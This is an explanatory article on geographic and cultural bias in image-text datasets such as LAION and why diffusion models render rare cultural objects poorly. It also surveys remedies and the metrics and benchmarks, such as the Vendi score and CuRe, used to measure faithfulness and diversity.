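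All these percentages exclude captions that name no place, which make up 55% of captions in Re-LAION and 58% in each of the other two datasets. In Re-LAION, the share is 83% for kitchens and 17% for hotels. People usually name the place when advertising a hotel, but have little reason to when showing a new worktop. The pictures with no named place could be more or less American than the rest.

Nobody knows where most of the images whose captions name no place were taken, and software that guesses a location from the picture itself cannot yet reliably fill the gap. In a test by Basu and colleagues, one such program, GeoCLIP, picked the right country for 40% of houses, 20% of kitchens and 16% of living rooms. The missing locations matter especially for default bias, because a prompt such as "a kitchen" resembles captions with no place name more than it resembles "a kitchen in Calgary".

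### Language, wealth and the real world

The mix of continents changes a great deal with the language of the captions. The table shows each continent's share of the LAION captions with an identified location, averaged over the subjects that Basu and colleagues studied in each language. They first translated the non-English captions into English, which may have added some errors.

| Continent | English | Spanish | Japanese | Hindi |
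|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8% | 18.0% | 14.7% | 2.8% |
| Europe | 30.8% | 40.9% | 10.3% | 3.0% |
| Asia | 16.7% | 11.0% | 70.4% | 92.6% |
| Oceania | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| South America | 1.6% | 26.4% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

South America's share is about 16 times as high in Spanish as in English, so part of its absence from English data comes from the choice of language. Adding Spanish, Japanese or Hindi captions would not raise Africa's share. In Greek, the fifth language in the study, Africa's share is 3.8%, about the same as in English. It might well be higher in Arabic, French and Swahili, which the study did not cover.

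Among the English captions, a country's share has a correlation of 0.82 with its gross domestic product (GDP) across the three datasets. In Re-LAION, the correlation is 0.22 with GDP per person and 0.26 with population. A country's share therefore follows the size of its economy more closely than its wealth per person or its population. If the 0.82 figure is an ordinary correlation, the United States may account for much of it, because it is far ahead of most countries in both GDP and number of captions.

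An uneven count can be accurate. Mongolia has no coast, so an accurate dataset would have few pictures of Mongolian beaches. Basu and colleagues therefore compared eight subjects with real-world statistics, and called a country underrepresented if its share of the pictures was less than two-thirds of its real-world share. On average, 34% of countries were underrepresented, and another 32% had more than 1.5 times their real-world share. Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented, while the United States was consistently above the 1.5 threshold.

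For its real-world figures, the team used average elevation for mountains and exports for jewelry, which are poor measures of how many peaks a country has or how many people there wear earrings. The comparison for houses is more reliable because it uses the number of households. By that measure, 47.5% of countries had too few pictures of houses.

The counting method can even change which country comes first. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, a study mainly about people, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2026) also searched the captions for country names and adjectives such as "French". China came first, with 1.78 million images, followed by France, the United States and India, while the United Kingdom was eleventh. The search covered every subject, not just 20, but it also missed captions that named only a city or a state. An American seller is more likely to write "Texas" than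 "United States". "China" can also mean porcelain or the place where a product was made, and fewer than a quarter of the images with "China" in the caption showed a person.

One country can have more pictures in the data than another but less variety among them. The Re-LAION sample had 715 pictures of Norwegian roads and 274 of Mexican ones. Basu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of clearly different pictures in a set, and got 8.8 for Norway and 14.0 for Mexico. The Norwegian pictures mostly show roads through mountains and other scenery. The Mexican pictures contain more people and vehicles, and their captions mention the police, the state and migrants.

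Some of the extra variety in the Mexican pictures comes from things other than roads, so the higher score does not mean that the dataset shows Mexican roads better. The captions also suggest that many of these pictures illustrated the news. Even if both countries had the same number of pictures, a model trained on these two sets could learn to associate Norwegian roads with beauty and Mexican roads with police stops.

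### Who appears, and with which words

Girrbach and colleagues ran a person detector on the 376 million LAION-400M images they could still download in 2022. After dropping figures too small to judge, they kept about 200 million figures in 107.5 million images. Their classifiers labelled 42% of these figures as men and 35% as women. The rest were unclear or showed people of both genders in one frame.

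The classifier labelled about 28% of figures as White, roughly four times as many as Black, the next largest group. More than half of figures had no clear race or ethnicity label, so White people make up over half of those that did. Their true share may be higher, because the classifier marked White people as unclear more often than others.

A machine assigns these labels from people's appearance, so they may differ from how those people would describe themselves. The gender labels allow only for men and women, but they matched human judgement in 95% and 90% of cases on two other datasets. The race labels are weaker because of how the team built them. It first collected pictures whose captions contained related words, such as the names of countries. Three AI models then labelled a million cropped figures for each of seven groups. The team kept a figure as a training example only if all three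 models agreed with each other and with the caption.

Of the figures found with words for Black people, 33.5% passed this test, compared with 2.7% of those found with words for Latinos. The classifier therefore learned what Latinos look like from the small minority whom three other models all classified as Latino. It was 87% accurate on examples chosen in the same way, but is probably less accurate on ordinary pictures, where fewer people fit the common image of their group.

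Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, such as "thief", "terrorist" and "suspect", and compared each group's share of the matching images with its share of all labelled images. The share of people labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher in the crime-related images, or about three times their share overall. The share was 51% higher for Black people and 57% higher for men, and 22% lower for both White and East Asian people.

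When a caption contains a crime word, the person in the picture may be a victim, a lawyer or an actor rather than a criminal. Some words on the list also have other meanings, such as "battery", which appears in advertisements for phones, and "assault", which can describe a type of rifle. These errors add noise, but they don't obviously explain why one group's share would triple.

The tone of the captions shows a similar pattern. Among non-neutral captions, an automatic scoring tool rated 40% of those for people labelled Middle Eastern as negative, the highest share for any group, compared with 33% for men and 21% for women. News photographs could explain this pattern if English-language websites mostly show the region in reports of war, but the study did not trace where the pictures came from.

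Girrbach and colleagues also looked for the topics most strongly tied to each group, meaning those that appear with it more often than chance would predict. These included Islam, firearms and the military for Middle Eastern men, and markets and fruit for Southeast Asian women. The topics for White people were mostly general, such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers, which fits the idea that White people are the default in the data.

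This last analysis used descriptions written by an AI model instead of the original captions, so some of the associations may come from that model. The results may also be circular. If the classifier relies on a headscarf to label a woman as Middle Eastern, the analysis will link Middle Eastern women with Islam. Matching the descriptions to topics also caused errors. The programming language Java was listed as typical of Southeast Asians because of the Indonesian island, and the sport of curling ranked second for Black women, presumably because the descriptions mentioned curly hair.

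## How a rare concept becomes a wrong picture

A concept's rarity in the training data doesn't fully explain why a request for a Ghanaian dumpling produces a picture of a bank. The error can start in training, in the encoding of the prompt or during generation. Researchers have studied these steps mostly with small networks and simplified mathematics, so the evidence linking rarity to error is stronger for some steps than for others.

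### Few chances to learn

Suppose that 1,000 of 2 billion training pairs show a jebena, the Ethiopian coffee pot, and that the network learns from batches of 2,048 pairs. A jebena then turns up about once in 977 batches:

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000\times 2{,}048}\approx 977$$

Even in that batch, the jebena picture is one of 2,048, so it has little effect on the weights. The next 976 batches contain no jebenas, and training on them may undo part of what the network has just learned. Each time a picture appears, it is also used at only one noise level. If there are 1,000 levels, a common choice, the network is trained on a jebena about once per level in one pass through the data.

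*The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) measured how much longer a rare class takes to learn. The experiment trained a small network on images of two handwritten digits and varied how much one of them counted in the loss, from 50% down to 10%. This has the same effect as varying that digit's share of the data. Learning time followed a power law:

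$$\text{time}\;\propto\;\text{share}^{-0.749}$$

By this rule, a digit that is ten times rarer takes about 5.6 times as long to learn, so it needs only about 56% as many appearances, perhaps because the two digits share strokes. The experiment stopped at a share of 10%, so it is weak evidence about the delay at one in two million.

Rarity may not be the main influence on what a network learns first. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified diffusion model in which each class is a cloud of points. The model learned the more varied class first. Frequency mattered less, although it could reverse the order in some conditions. In the paper's experiments, diffusion models trained on small greyscale pictures of clothing behaved in broadly the same way. A model can therefore start memorising the pictures of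 one class while it is still learning another, so no single point for stopping training suits every class.

### What the text encoder makes of an unfamiliar name

A common word like "house" usually has its own entry in the text encoder's vocabulary, but the encoder has to build a rare name from fragments that also occur in other words. The image network never receives the letters themselves. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 2, suggests that this made it harder for the system to draw legible writing.

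Rege and colleagues got a picture of a bank from the name "banku" alone, possibly because the two words share a fragment. They examined the pictures rather than the encoder's numbers, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

Extra words in a prompt can help without correcting how the model represents a rare name. *Magnet* (2024) explains that in CLIP's text encoder, the numbers for each word depend only on that word and the ones before it. In the prompt "banku, a dumpling from Ghana", the later words therefore cannot change the numbers for "banku". They can only add their own, and those for "dumpling" bring in whatever kinds of dumpling are common in the training data. Many newer systems add a second encoder that processes text in both directions, or use only that one, so this limitation can explain at most part of the problem.

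*Magnet* also tested 60 familiar objects with seven colours and found that the encoder ties some objects to their usual colour, especially those with a natural colour, such as bananas. The encoder's numbers for "wedding dress" may also be biased towards white before the image network runs, which would work against a prompt for a red one.

In one of Rege and colleagues' examples, DALL-E 3 received the prompt "amphora of Hermonax, a type of pottery from Greece" and produced pottery, but missed details specific to that kind of vessel. The jebena prompt named only the country, and the result looked nothing like pottery. Adding "a type of pottery" can point a model to the right category, but it doesn't describe the pot's shape.

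### Blur or substitution

A network that has learned little about jebenas is at least as likely to produce a sharp picture of the wrong object as a blurred picture of the right one. Squared-error training rewards averages, so the early steps are blurry, but later steps replace the blur with detail, as with the houses in the earlier example. Because the network has learned a great deal about jugs and vases, it can draw that detail from them.

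Nicoletti and colleagues' theory suggests why common classes have an advantage. In their model, the network can first tell a class apart during generation when

$$e^{-2t}\,N\,b_c\;\approx\;\text{constant}$$

Here $N$ is the number of values in an image, $b_c$ is the class's share of the data, and $e^{-t}$ is the strength of the clean image in the noisy mixture, which rises from near zero to 1 during generation. A class that is 100 times rarer needs a signal 10 times as strong, so it emerges later, when the picture may already have the layout of something common. For mild imbalances, such as 70 to 30, the theory predicts almost no delay in large images.

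The model in this theory receives no prompt. A name that the encoder recognises would identify the class from the first step and could remove much of the delay, though an unfamiliar name might not.

Controlled experiments show that rare classes take on features of common ones. *Class-Balancing Diffusion Models* (2023) trained on deliberately uneven datasets and found that picture quality was lower for rarer classes. *CORAL* (Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues, 2025) looked for a cause inside a network trained on 5,000 airplanes, 50 trucks and eight classes of intermediate size. In the network's narrowest layer, which holds a compressed description of the image, the descriptions of rare classes overlapped heavily with those of common ones. The classes were more distinct in a network trained on equal numbers of each.

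Having few pictures of a class doesn't seem to be enough to cause this. Rodriguez and colleagues also trained on a balanced set with few pictures of every class, and concluded that most of the overlap came from the imbalance. A model has more trouble learning trucks from 50 pictures when the set also has 5,000 pictures of airplanes than when it has 50 of airplanes. If the same holds for web data, adding more pictures of common things could make the generated pictures of rare things worse.

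Their evidence for the overlap comes partly from two-dimensional maps of high-dimensional data, which can distort distances. Their stronger evidence is that adding a training term that pushes classes apart improved the pictures. FID, which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from real ones, fell from 6.17 to 5.32. With an imbalance of 1,000 to 1, it fell from 13.05 to 11.03.

Another dataset had only six or seven training pictures of tulips, and two earlier methods for helping rare classes generated tulips with borrowed features. One produced small flowers with too much grass, a background typical of the common animal classes. The other produced tulips that resembled other flowers.

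The same pattern appears in a full-sized text-to-image model. Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues had Stable Diffusion draw each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and checked the pictures with a separate classifier (*Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, 2023). The classifier recognised 97.1% of the pictures for classes named in more than a million training captions, but only 52.2% for classes named in fewer than 10,000. Pay phones and oxygen masks were among the failures. Many of the wrong pictures were realistic and high-quality.

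Substitution is therefore the better documented failure. Ji and Adar write that rare or very specific topics tend to give "blurred or visually inaccurate results", but they scored whether a picture showed the right features and did not measure blur separately. Objects can also go missing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Cultural Gap in Text-to-Image Generation* that Stable Diffusion often failed to produce certain cultural objects requested in the prompt.

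### What guidance does to the less common look

A model can also know two versions of a thing and almost never draw one of them. Suppose that 90% of the training pictures for a prompt have look A and 10% have look B. The idealised guidance formula gives the ratio of A to B among the generated pictures:

$$\frac{p_w(A)}{p_w(B)}=r\left(\frac{r_c}{r}\right)^{w}$$

Here $r_c=9$ is the ratio among the prompt's own pictures, $r$ is the ratio in all the data, and $w$ is the guidance scale. If both looks are equally common in all the data, $r=1$ and a scale of 2 turns 9:1 into 81:1, so look B falls from 10% of pictures to about 1.2%. If all the data also splits 9:1, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the ratio stays at 9:1 at any scale.

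In the third case, B is rarer in the data as a whole than among the prompt's pictures, so guidance raises B's share, as happened with the old cars in the earlier India example. The table gives B's share of the generated pictures in all three cases.

| A to B in the data at large | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 10% | 1.2% | 0.14% |
| 90 to 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 99 to 1 | 10% | 55% | 93% |

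So guidance favours whichever look distinguishes the prompt's pictures from other pictures, whether or not it is a minority look. A local style that is also common elsewhere can therefore be generated less often.

*Don't Play Favorites* (2023) gives the equivalent formula for an older kind of guidance that relies on a separate classifier. Real samplers follow the formula only approximately because they combine the two noise predictions afresh at every noise level. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) point out in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* that the combined prediction doesn't correspond to any valid probability model. At the common default scale of 7.5, the formula gives one B in about 14 million pictures for the first row of the table, but that figure shouldn't be taken literally.

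In their analysis, generation instead goes through three stages. In the first, while the noise is heavy, guidance pulls every picture towards the average of the looks, weighted by frequency and multiplied by the guidance scale. If look A is at +1 on a line and look B is at −1, a 90 to 10 split in favour of A gives a weighted average of 0.8. A guidance scale of 2 moves the target to 1.6, which is beyond A and even further from B.

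In the middle stage, each picture settles on one look. Guidance speeds this up but doesn't shrink the region that leads to B. But few pictures are still in that region, because the first stage has moved most of them out. In the last stage, guidance makes pictures with the same look more alike in their details.

The mathematics assumes that all pictures together form one simple cloud in which A and B are equally likely, so it covers only the first row of the table. Jin and colleagues also ran experiments on full-sized diffusion models, where strong guidance early in generation reduced the overall variety of the pictures and strong guidance late reduced variation in fine detail.

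If B's region survives, the model should be able to reach it from different starting noise. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) tested this idea on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with guidance scales from 3.5 to 7.5. Higher scales reduced diversity, but choosing the starting noise more carefully increased it at every scale tested. Evidently, the model can still produce some of the variety that guidance removes.

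### Searching for a better starting point

Samuel and colleagues asked the same question about rare concepts and were puzzled that a model should fail on objects it had seen thousands of times. The failure is surprising because Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated that Stable Diffusion models begin to imitate a person's face or an art style after about 200 to 600 training images.

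The two figures are not directly comparable. Samuel and colleagues counted captions, whereas Verma and colleagues counted only images that showed the person or style, on average 60% of those whose captions mentioned it. A new face also has more in common with the other images in the data, which include millions of faces, than an oxygen mask does.

Samuel and colleagues propose that training on a common concept covers much of the range of possible starting noise, while training on a rare one covers only a small part. Most seeds would then fail for a rare concept, but a few regions of noise would still work. Their method, SeedSelect, searches for those regions using reference photographs. It generates a picture from random noise and compares it with the photographs, using both CLIP's description of the content and the model's own compressed version of the image. It then adjusts the starting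 noise to reduce the difference and repeats the process, without changing the model's weights.

Three to five photographs are usually enough, although the main tests used up to 50 per class. For classes with fewer than 10,000 captions, the table shows the percentage of generated pictures that a classifier recognised. The last column gives each classifier's published accuracy on real photographs of all classes.

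| Test | Random noise | Noise chosen by SeedSelect | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (256 classes) | 52.2 | 76.1 | 88.2 |
| CUB, bird species (178 classes) | 52.0 | 80.9 | 93.1 |
| iNaturalist, plants and animals (7,070 classes) | 26.9 | 68.8 | 83.8 |

Human raters also favoured SeedSelect, which makes it less likely that the search merely found pictures that fool a classifier. For rare ImageNet classes, they chose SeedSelect's picture 69% of the time, one from a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 16%, and neither 15%.

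Since the weights stayed fixed, the model must already have been able to draw these pictures, but it is less clear whether it had linked them to the right names. The starting noise consists of thousands of numbers, which the search can use to carry over colours and shapes from the photographs. A model that has learned only what birds look like in general might produce a passable Mountain Bluebird this way. Running the search without the name in the prompt would help to test this, since equally good pictures would mean that the name was contributing nothing.

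The averages may also combine classes that succeed with half of all seeds and classes that fail with almost every seed. Only the second kind needs a search, because for the first a user could generate several pictures and keep the best. The chosen noise is specific to one prompt, so "a pay phone in the rain" needs its own search.

### Strengthening a weak cultural signal

SeedSelect's tests covered objects and species. In *Where Culture Fades*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for unused cultural knowledge in two multilingual models, PEA-Diffusion and AltDiffusion. They collected 7,932 photographs from 15 language regions and wrote two prompts for each in the local language. One named only the object, such as "silver milk jug", and the other also named the culture. Two AI models then classified each generated picture as one of the 15 cultures or "unrecognisable". Random guessing would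 be right about 6% of the time.

The researchers first found the layer of each text encoder in which a culture word most affects the noun it describes. They then applied a sparse autoencoder to that layer. This tool breaks a network's activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The words for each culture strongly activated a different handful of features. The researchers switched these features off in some tests and amplified them about sevenfold in others. The table shows the percentage of pictures assigned to the right culture.

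| Prompt and change to the encoder | PEA-Diffusion | AltDiffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 21.7 | 23.1 |
| Object only, culture features amplified | 33.9 | 30.1 |
| Object only, random features amplified | 21.0 | 20.4 |
| Object and culture | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Object and culture, culture features switched off | 7.7 | 12.0 |
| Object and culture, random features switched off | 33.0 | 42.5 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models encode more about these cultures than appears in their pictures, because the relevant features activate too weakly when a prompt names only an object. In a further test, they kept the same neutral English prompt and seed and amplified the features for China, Japan, Italy, Germany or Ukraine. Each set of features gave the picture a visibly different style.

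For PEA-Diffusion, amplifying the features worked about as well as naming the culture in the prompt. This is good evidence that the image network can draw the styles, and it suggests that amplification does much the same thing as adding the missing word. For AltDiffusion, naming the culture worked much better than amplifying the features.

The comparison with random features is weaker than it looks because a sparse autoencoder leaves most features at zero for any given prompt, and switching off or multiplying a zero changes nothing. Random features that were active would have made a stricter comparison. The researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis with several kinds of support, and don't claim to have proved what any single feature causes.

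They also repaired the models by fine-tuning, adding a small module to the same layer and training it on the benchmark's photographs. With object-only prompts, this raised the scores to 36.6 for PEA-Diffusion and 32.7 for AltDiffusion. Because the module was trained on new pictures, its success is weaker evidence of what the models had already learned. Fine-tuning carried over better than amplification to 100 captions from outside the benchmark. It raised PEA-Diffusion's score from 15 to 35, while amplification raised it only to 22, a gain that could be due to chance with so few captions.

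Weak activation leaves much unexplained. Even when the prompt named the culture, the graders assigned more than half of the pictures to another culture or to none. Some objects, such as a metal box, may look much the same everywhere, and the graders make mistakes, but some of the knowledge may also be missing. The 15 regions include China, Japan, Germany and Italy, which are all well represented online. The languages include neither Hindi nor Amharic. A general Italian style is also much easier to learn than the shape of a particular Ethiopian pot.

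A drawback of the score is that it rewards pictures that display typical signs of a culture, because a grader can recognise the culture only from those signs. Experts removed stereotyped photographs and captions from the benchmark, but stronger amplification still pushed pictures towards a culture's typical features. Whether a milk jug should look Turkish because someone asked for it in Turkish depends on what users want, which the score doesn't measure.

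### Rare combinations and the rarest objects

Models can also fail when every word in the prompt is common. Kang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*, found that a newer type of diffusion model could draw a child riding a swing but struggled with a carrot riding one. When they spread the numbers representing the prompt's words further apart at each stage of the network, the words stayed more distinct and the odd elements appeared more clearly, without retraining.

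By itself, spreading the numbers out moved them towards the prompt's meaning only about 75% of the time in a test with 500 seeds. In the other cases, the pictures often left out the unusual element, so the final method includes a correction. These results are strong evidence that the model has knowledge it doesn't use, but this was an easier case because the model had seen plenty of carrots and plenty of swings. They don't show whether the same change would help with a name that the encoder barely knows.

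For the rarest concepts, the model probably does lack the knowledge. Samuel and colleagues report that when a concept had only a few examples in the training data, even carefully chosen noise gave poor pictures. DALL-E 3's failed jebenas could be due to either missing knowledge or unsuitable noise. Outside researchers can't check with a search like SeedSelect, because it needs the model's weights, which OpenAI has not released.

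## How faithfulness and diversity are measured

A classifier trained to identify birds can check whether a generated Mountain Bluebird has the right colours, but few classifiers can recognise banku or a jebena. For most cultural subjects, researchers use more general measures, which compare a generated picture with photographs, with a text, or with other generated pictures. They test each measure against human ratings, usually with a rank correlation. It is 1 if the measure and the raters rank the pictures in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

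### Comparing pictures with photographs

One can check faithfulness by running a generated picture and a real photograph through an image encoder and calculating the cosine similarity of their embeddings. LAION used the same measure to compare images with captions.

The result depends on which differences the encoder picks up. Rege and colleagues used an encoder called DINOv2 to compare Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures of omurice (a Japanese omelette with rice) and chicken biryani with photographs of each dish. The two pictures got similar scores, 0.67 for the omurice and 0.62 for the biryani. But when people from each dish's country rated how likely they would be to find such a dish there, on a scale from 0 to 1, the omurice got 0.83 and the biryani 0.31. The encoder may represent most plates of rice in similar ways.

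Similarity also says nothing about variety, because it scores one picture at a time. Precision and recall compare a whole set of generated pictures with a whole set of photographs:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{generated pictures close to some photograph}}{\text{all generated pictures}}$$

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{photographs close to some generated picture}}{\text{all photographs}}$$

Precision measures how realistic the generated images are, and recall measures how much of the variety in the reference images they cover. Suppose 70 of 100 reference photographs show American suburban houses and the other 30 show houses from elsewhere. A model that generates only convincing American suburban houses has a precision of 100% and a recall of about 70%.

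In a common version, a generated picture counts as close to a photograph if it is no further away than that photograph's third-nearest neighbour among the photographs. This works badly for rare subjects. If only four photographs of banku are available, each one's third-nearest neighbour is the furthest of the other three, so the limit is loose and a generic dumpling may well fall within it. Recall also ignores proportions, since a handful of generated Ghanaian houses among thousands of American ones can cover the Ghanaian photographs. And if tourists took the reference photographs, high recall means only that the model covers what tourists photographed.

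### Comparing pictures with words

The CLIP score that LAION used to filter captions can also measure how well a generated picture matches its prompt. It is easy to use because it needs no photographs for comparison, but as in filtering, it works poorly for words that CLIP has barely learned.

Naming the country instead doesn't help much. One earlier method scores how well each picture matches a sentence stating that the image is culturally relevant to a given country. In an example from Rege and colleagues, a picture of a Mexican sombrero scored 0.13 and one of a toquilla, a straw hat from Ecuador, scored 0.11. Raters from the two countries gave the same pictures 1.00 and 0.17.

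Question-answering checks use a larger model that can analyze the picture in more detail. Some split the prompt into questions, such as whether the picture shows a bride, and count the correct answers. VQAScore uses a single question, whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, and takes the probability the model assigns to "yes" as the score.

Such checks can miss details that the prompt doesn't mention. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, give the example of a Hindu wedding, where many people would expect a sacred fire. They took pairs of pictures made from the same prompt and tested how often each measure ranked the two pictures in the same order as human raters. Random guessing would agree with the raters 50% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with them on 72.5% of pairs, VQAScore on 76.8%, and a small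 model that Chang and Chen had trained for the task on 83.5%.

The trained model had an advantage because it learned from other pairs in the same benchmark, CulturalFrames. Chang and Chen also removed the roughly 9% of pairs with the closest human scores, which made the test easier for every measure.

### Comparing pictures with each other

*The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced the measure of variety that Basu and colleagues used on photographs of roads. It needs neither reference photographs nor prompts. For $N$ pictures, one fills a table $K$ with the similarity of every pair, where 1 means identical and 0 means wholly different. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N$ of $K/N$ are numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the set divides into distinct kinds. The score is

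$$\text{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

where a zero eigenvalue contributes nothing. With four pictures, the results look like this:

| Four pictures | Eigenvalues above zero | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 1 |
| Three identical, one wholly different | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| All wholly different | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |

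A rare kind of picture adds little. If 90 of 100 pictures show one American house and 10 show one Ghanaian house, the score is 1.38, although the set contains two kinds of house. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers a family of variants, some of which respond more strongly to rare kinds:

$$\text{VS}_q=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

With $q=0.5$, the same hundred houses score 1.6. As $q$ approaches 1, the formula becomes the ordinary Vendi score.

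No version of the score measures whether the pictures are accurate. Four pictures of jebenas, each wrong in a different way, could score close to 4, much higher than four accurate ones would. Clutter also raises the score, as people and vehicles did in the photographs of Mexican roads.

The quality-weighted Vendi score, which the cultural benchmark CUBE uses, tries to correct this by multiplying diversity by the average quality $s$ of the pictures:

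$$\text{qVS}=\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s(x_i)\Big)\times\text{VS}$$

Four completely different pictures with an average quality of 0.5 would score 2. The quality figure comes from a model trained to predict which pictures people generally prefer, so an attractive picture of a generic dumpling can raise the score as much as an accurate picture of banku.

### The CuRe benchmark

Rege and colleagues tested all these kinds of measure on cultural subjects. They built the CuRe benchmark from the categories of Wikimedia, the family of sites that includes Wikipedia. It has 300 artefacts from 64 countries, with 50 each in architecture, art, celebrations, fashion, food and people (famous actors, politicians and the like). Each artefact also belongs to one of 32 narrower categories, such as hats or dumplings. They excluded a country from any category in which it had fewer than four photographs,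 so the benchmark leaves out the things that people photograph least.

For each artefact, Rege and colleagues wrote four prompts with increasing amounts of information. For jiaozi, a Chinese dumpling, one prompt gave only the name, one added "a type of dumpling", one added "from China", and one added both. They reasoned that a system that has already learned what jiaozi are should draw much the same thing from all four prompts, and they based three scores on this idea.

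The first is the similarity score that gave 0.83 for pierogi and 0.49 for banku, by comparing pictures made from the name alone with pictures of the general category. A variant measures how much the similarity changes when the prompt adds the category:

$$\Delta=0.5+\text{sim}(\text{name and category},\ \text{category})-\text{sim}(\text{name},\ \text{category})$$

Suppose that adding "a type of dumpling" raises the score for banku from 0.49 to 0.80 and the score for pierogi from 0.83 to 0.85. Then $\Delta$ is 0.81 for banku and 0.52 for pierogi, and the higher figure suggests that the system had learned little about the name "banku".

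The text score for a picture made from the name is the average of how well it matches the name and how well it matches the category and country. The diversity score is the average visual difference across all 120 pairs in a pool of four pictures from each of the four prompts, measured with LPIPS, an older metric. A low diversity score means the extra information barely changed the pictures.

These scores don't require photographs, but they measure whether the system associates banku with dumplings, not whether it draws banku correctly. A system that drew banku perfectly could even get a low similarity score if real banku looks little like the system's default dumplings.

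The team hired three raters for each picture, all with the nationality of the country concerned. In 2,700 surveys, they judged pictures from FLUX.1 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Stable Diffusion 1.5. On five-point scales, they rated how similar each picture was to four real photographs, how likely it was to show the named artefact, and how likely people were to find such a thing in the raters' country. They also rated how offensive and how stereotypical the picture was.

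The table shows rank correlations with the ratings of similarity to photographs. Negative correlations are expected for $\Delta$ and CuRe's diversity score.

| Automatic score | FLUX.1 [dev] | SD 3.5 Large | SD 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to photographs (DINOv2) | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Match with the name | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Match with the country only | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Vendi score of the category | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
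| CuRe: similarity to the category (DINOv2) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| CuRe: $\Delta$ on adding the category (DINOv2) | −0.32 | −0.35 | −0.01 |
| CuRe: text score, category and country | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| CuRe: diversity | −0.30 | −0.29 | −0.11 |

Rege and colleagues write that no automatic score exceeded 0.51, although their results include the 0.52 above. CuRe's text score is only slightly better than matching the picture with the name. $\Delta$ works about as well as the simpler similarity score on the two newer systems, but it is useless on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

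The Vendi score failed partly because Rege and colleagues calculated one score for each category, so all noodle dishes drawn by a system share a score, while the human ratings differ from dish to dish. Most of the other diversity scores correlated negatively with the ratings. The team sees this as a trade-off between accuracy and diversity, but a system may also draw something different each time because it hasn't learned what an artefact looks like.

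Ratings from three people are noisy, which limits how closely any score can match them. If half the variation in the average ratings were noise, even a perfect measure would reach an ordinary correlation of only about 0.71. When raters ranked the four photographs by similarity to the generated picture, their agreement was about 0.77, compared with 0.5 for random rankings. Agreement between the image encoders and the raters was almost as high, at about 0.75.

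On the question about finding such a thing in one's country, Stable Diffusion 3.5 averaged 2.99 out of 5, FLUX averaged 2.81 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 2.72. The small gap between the two Stable Diffusion models is surprising, because people generally have a strong preference for the newer one. In Image Arena, where users choose between two pictures made from the same prompt, version 3.5 had an Elo rating of 1028 and version 1.5 had 587. With a gap of about 440 points, the newer model should win about 93% of the time.

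Elo points and points on a five-point scale are different units, and a small but consistent advantage can win many contests. The prompts also differ, since Image Arena uses detailed descriptions while the raters answered this question about pictures made from the name alone. Still, the result suggests that over the years models have improved much less on cultural subjects than in general appeal.

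Differences between regions were also smaller than one might expect. Stable Diffusion 3.5 averaged 3.02 for artefacts from developed economies and 2.96 for those from developing ones. FLUX averaged 3.29 for North America, but its 2.77 for Europe was slightly below its 2.83 for Africa. Different people rated each country's artefacts, so some of these differences may come from how strictly they scored.

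An automatic score can also overrate a generator trained on the same data as the scoring model, which Rege and colleagues call generative entanglement. A CLIP model trained on LAION gave three Stable Diffusion models text scores of 0.24 to 0.26, and gave FLUX, Ideogram 2.0 and DALL-E 3 scores of 0.21 to 0.22. The team suspects this is because Stable Diffusion was also trained on LAION. But the Stable Diffusion models also scored higher with OpenAI's original CLIP and Google's newer SigLIP 2, so shared data is at most part of the explanation.

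### AI models as judges

Multimodal models, which process both images and text, can answer the same questions as human raters. The scores from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had correlations of about 0.40 with CuRe's similarity ratings, no better than those from a simple image encoder. Its written explanations included made-up details about Ghanaian jollof rice, and it described a picture of Chuseok, a Korean harvest festival, as accurate to Chinese culture.

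Part of the problem may be that these models know some places much better than others. Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, showed several models 100 photographs from each of 211 countries and territories and asked where each was taken. The models were right 49.1% of the time for South Asia, 11.8% for Central Africa and 11.1% for Central America. Many of the photographs contain few clues to their location, and these may be scarcer in some regions than in others. When the models chose from five similar countries, their accuracy for Central America rose to 69.7%, slightly above South Asia's 69.0%.

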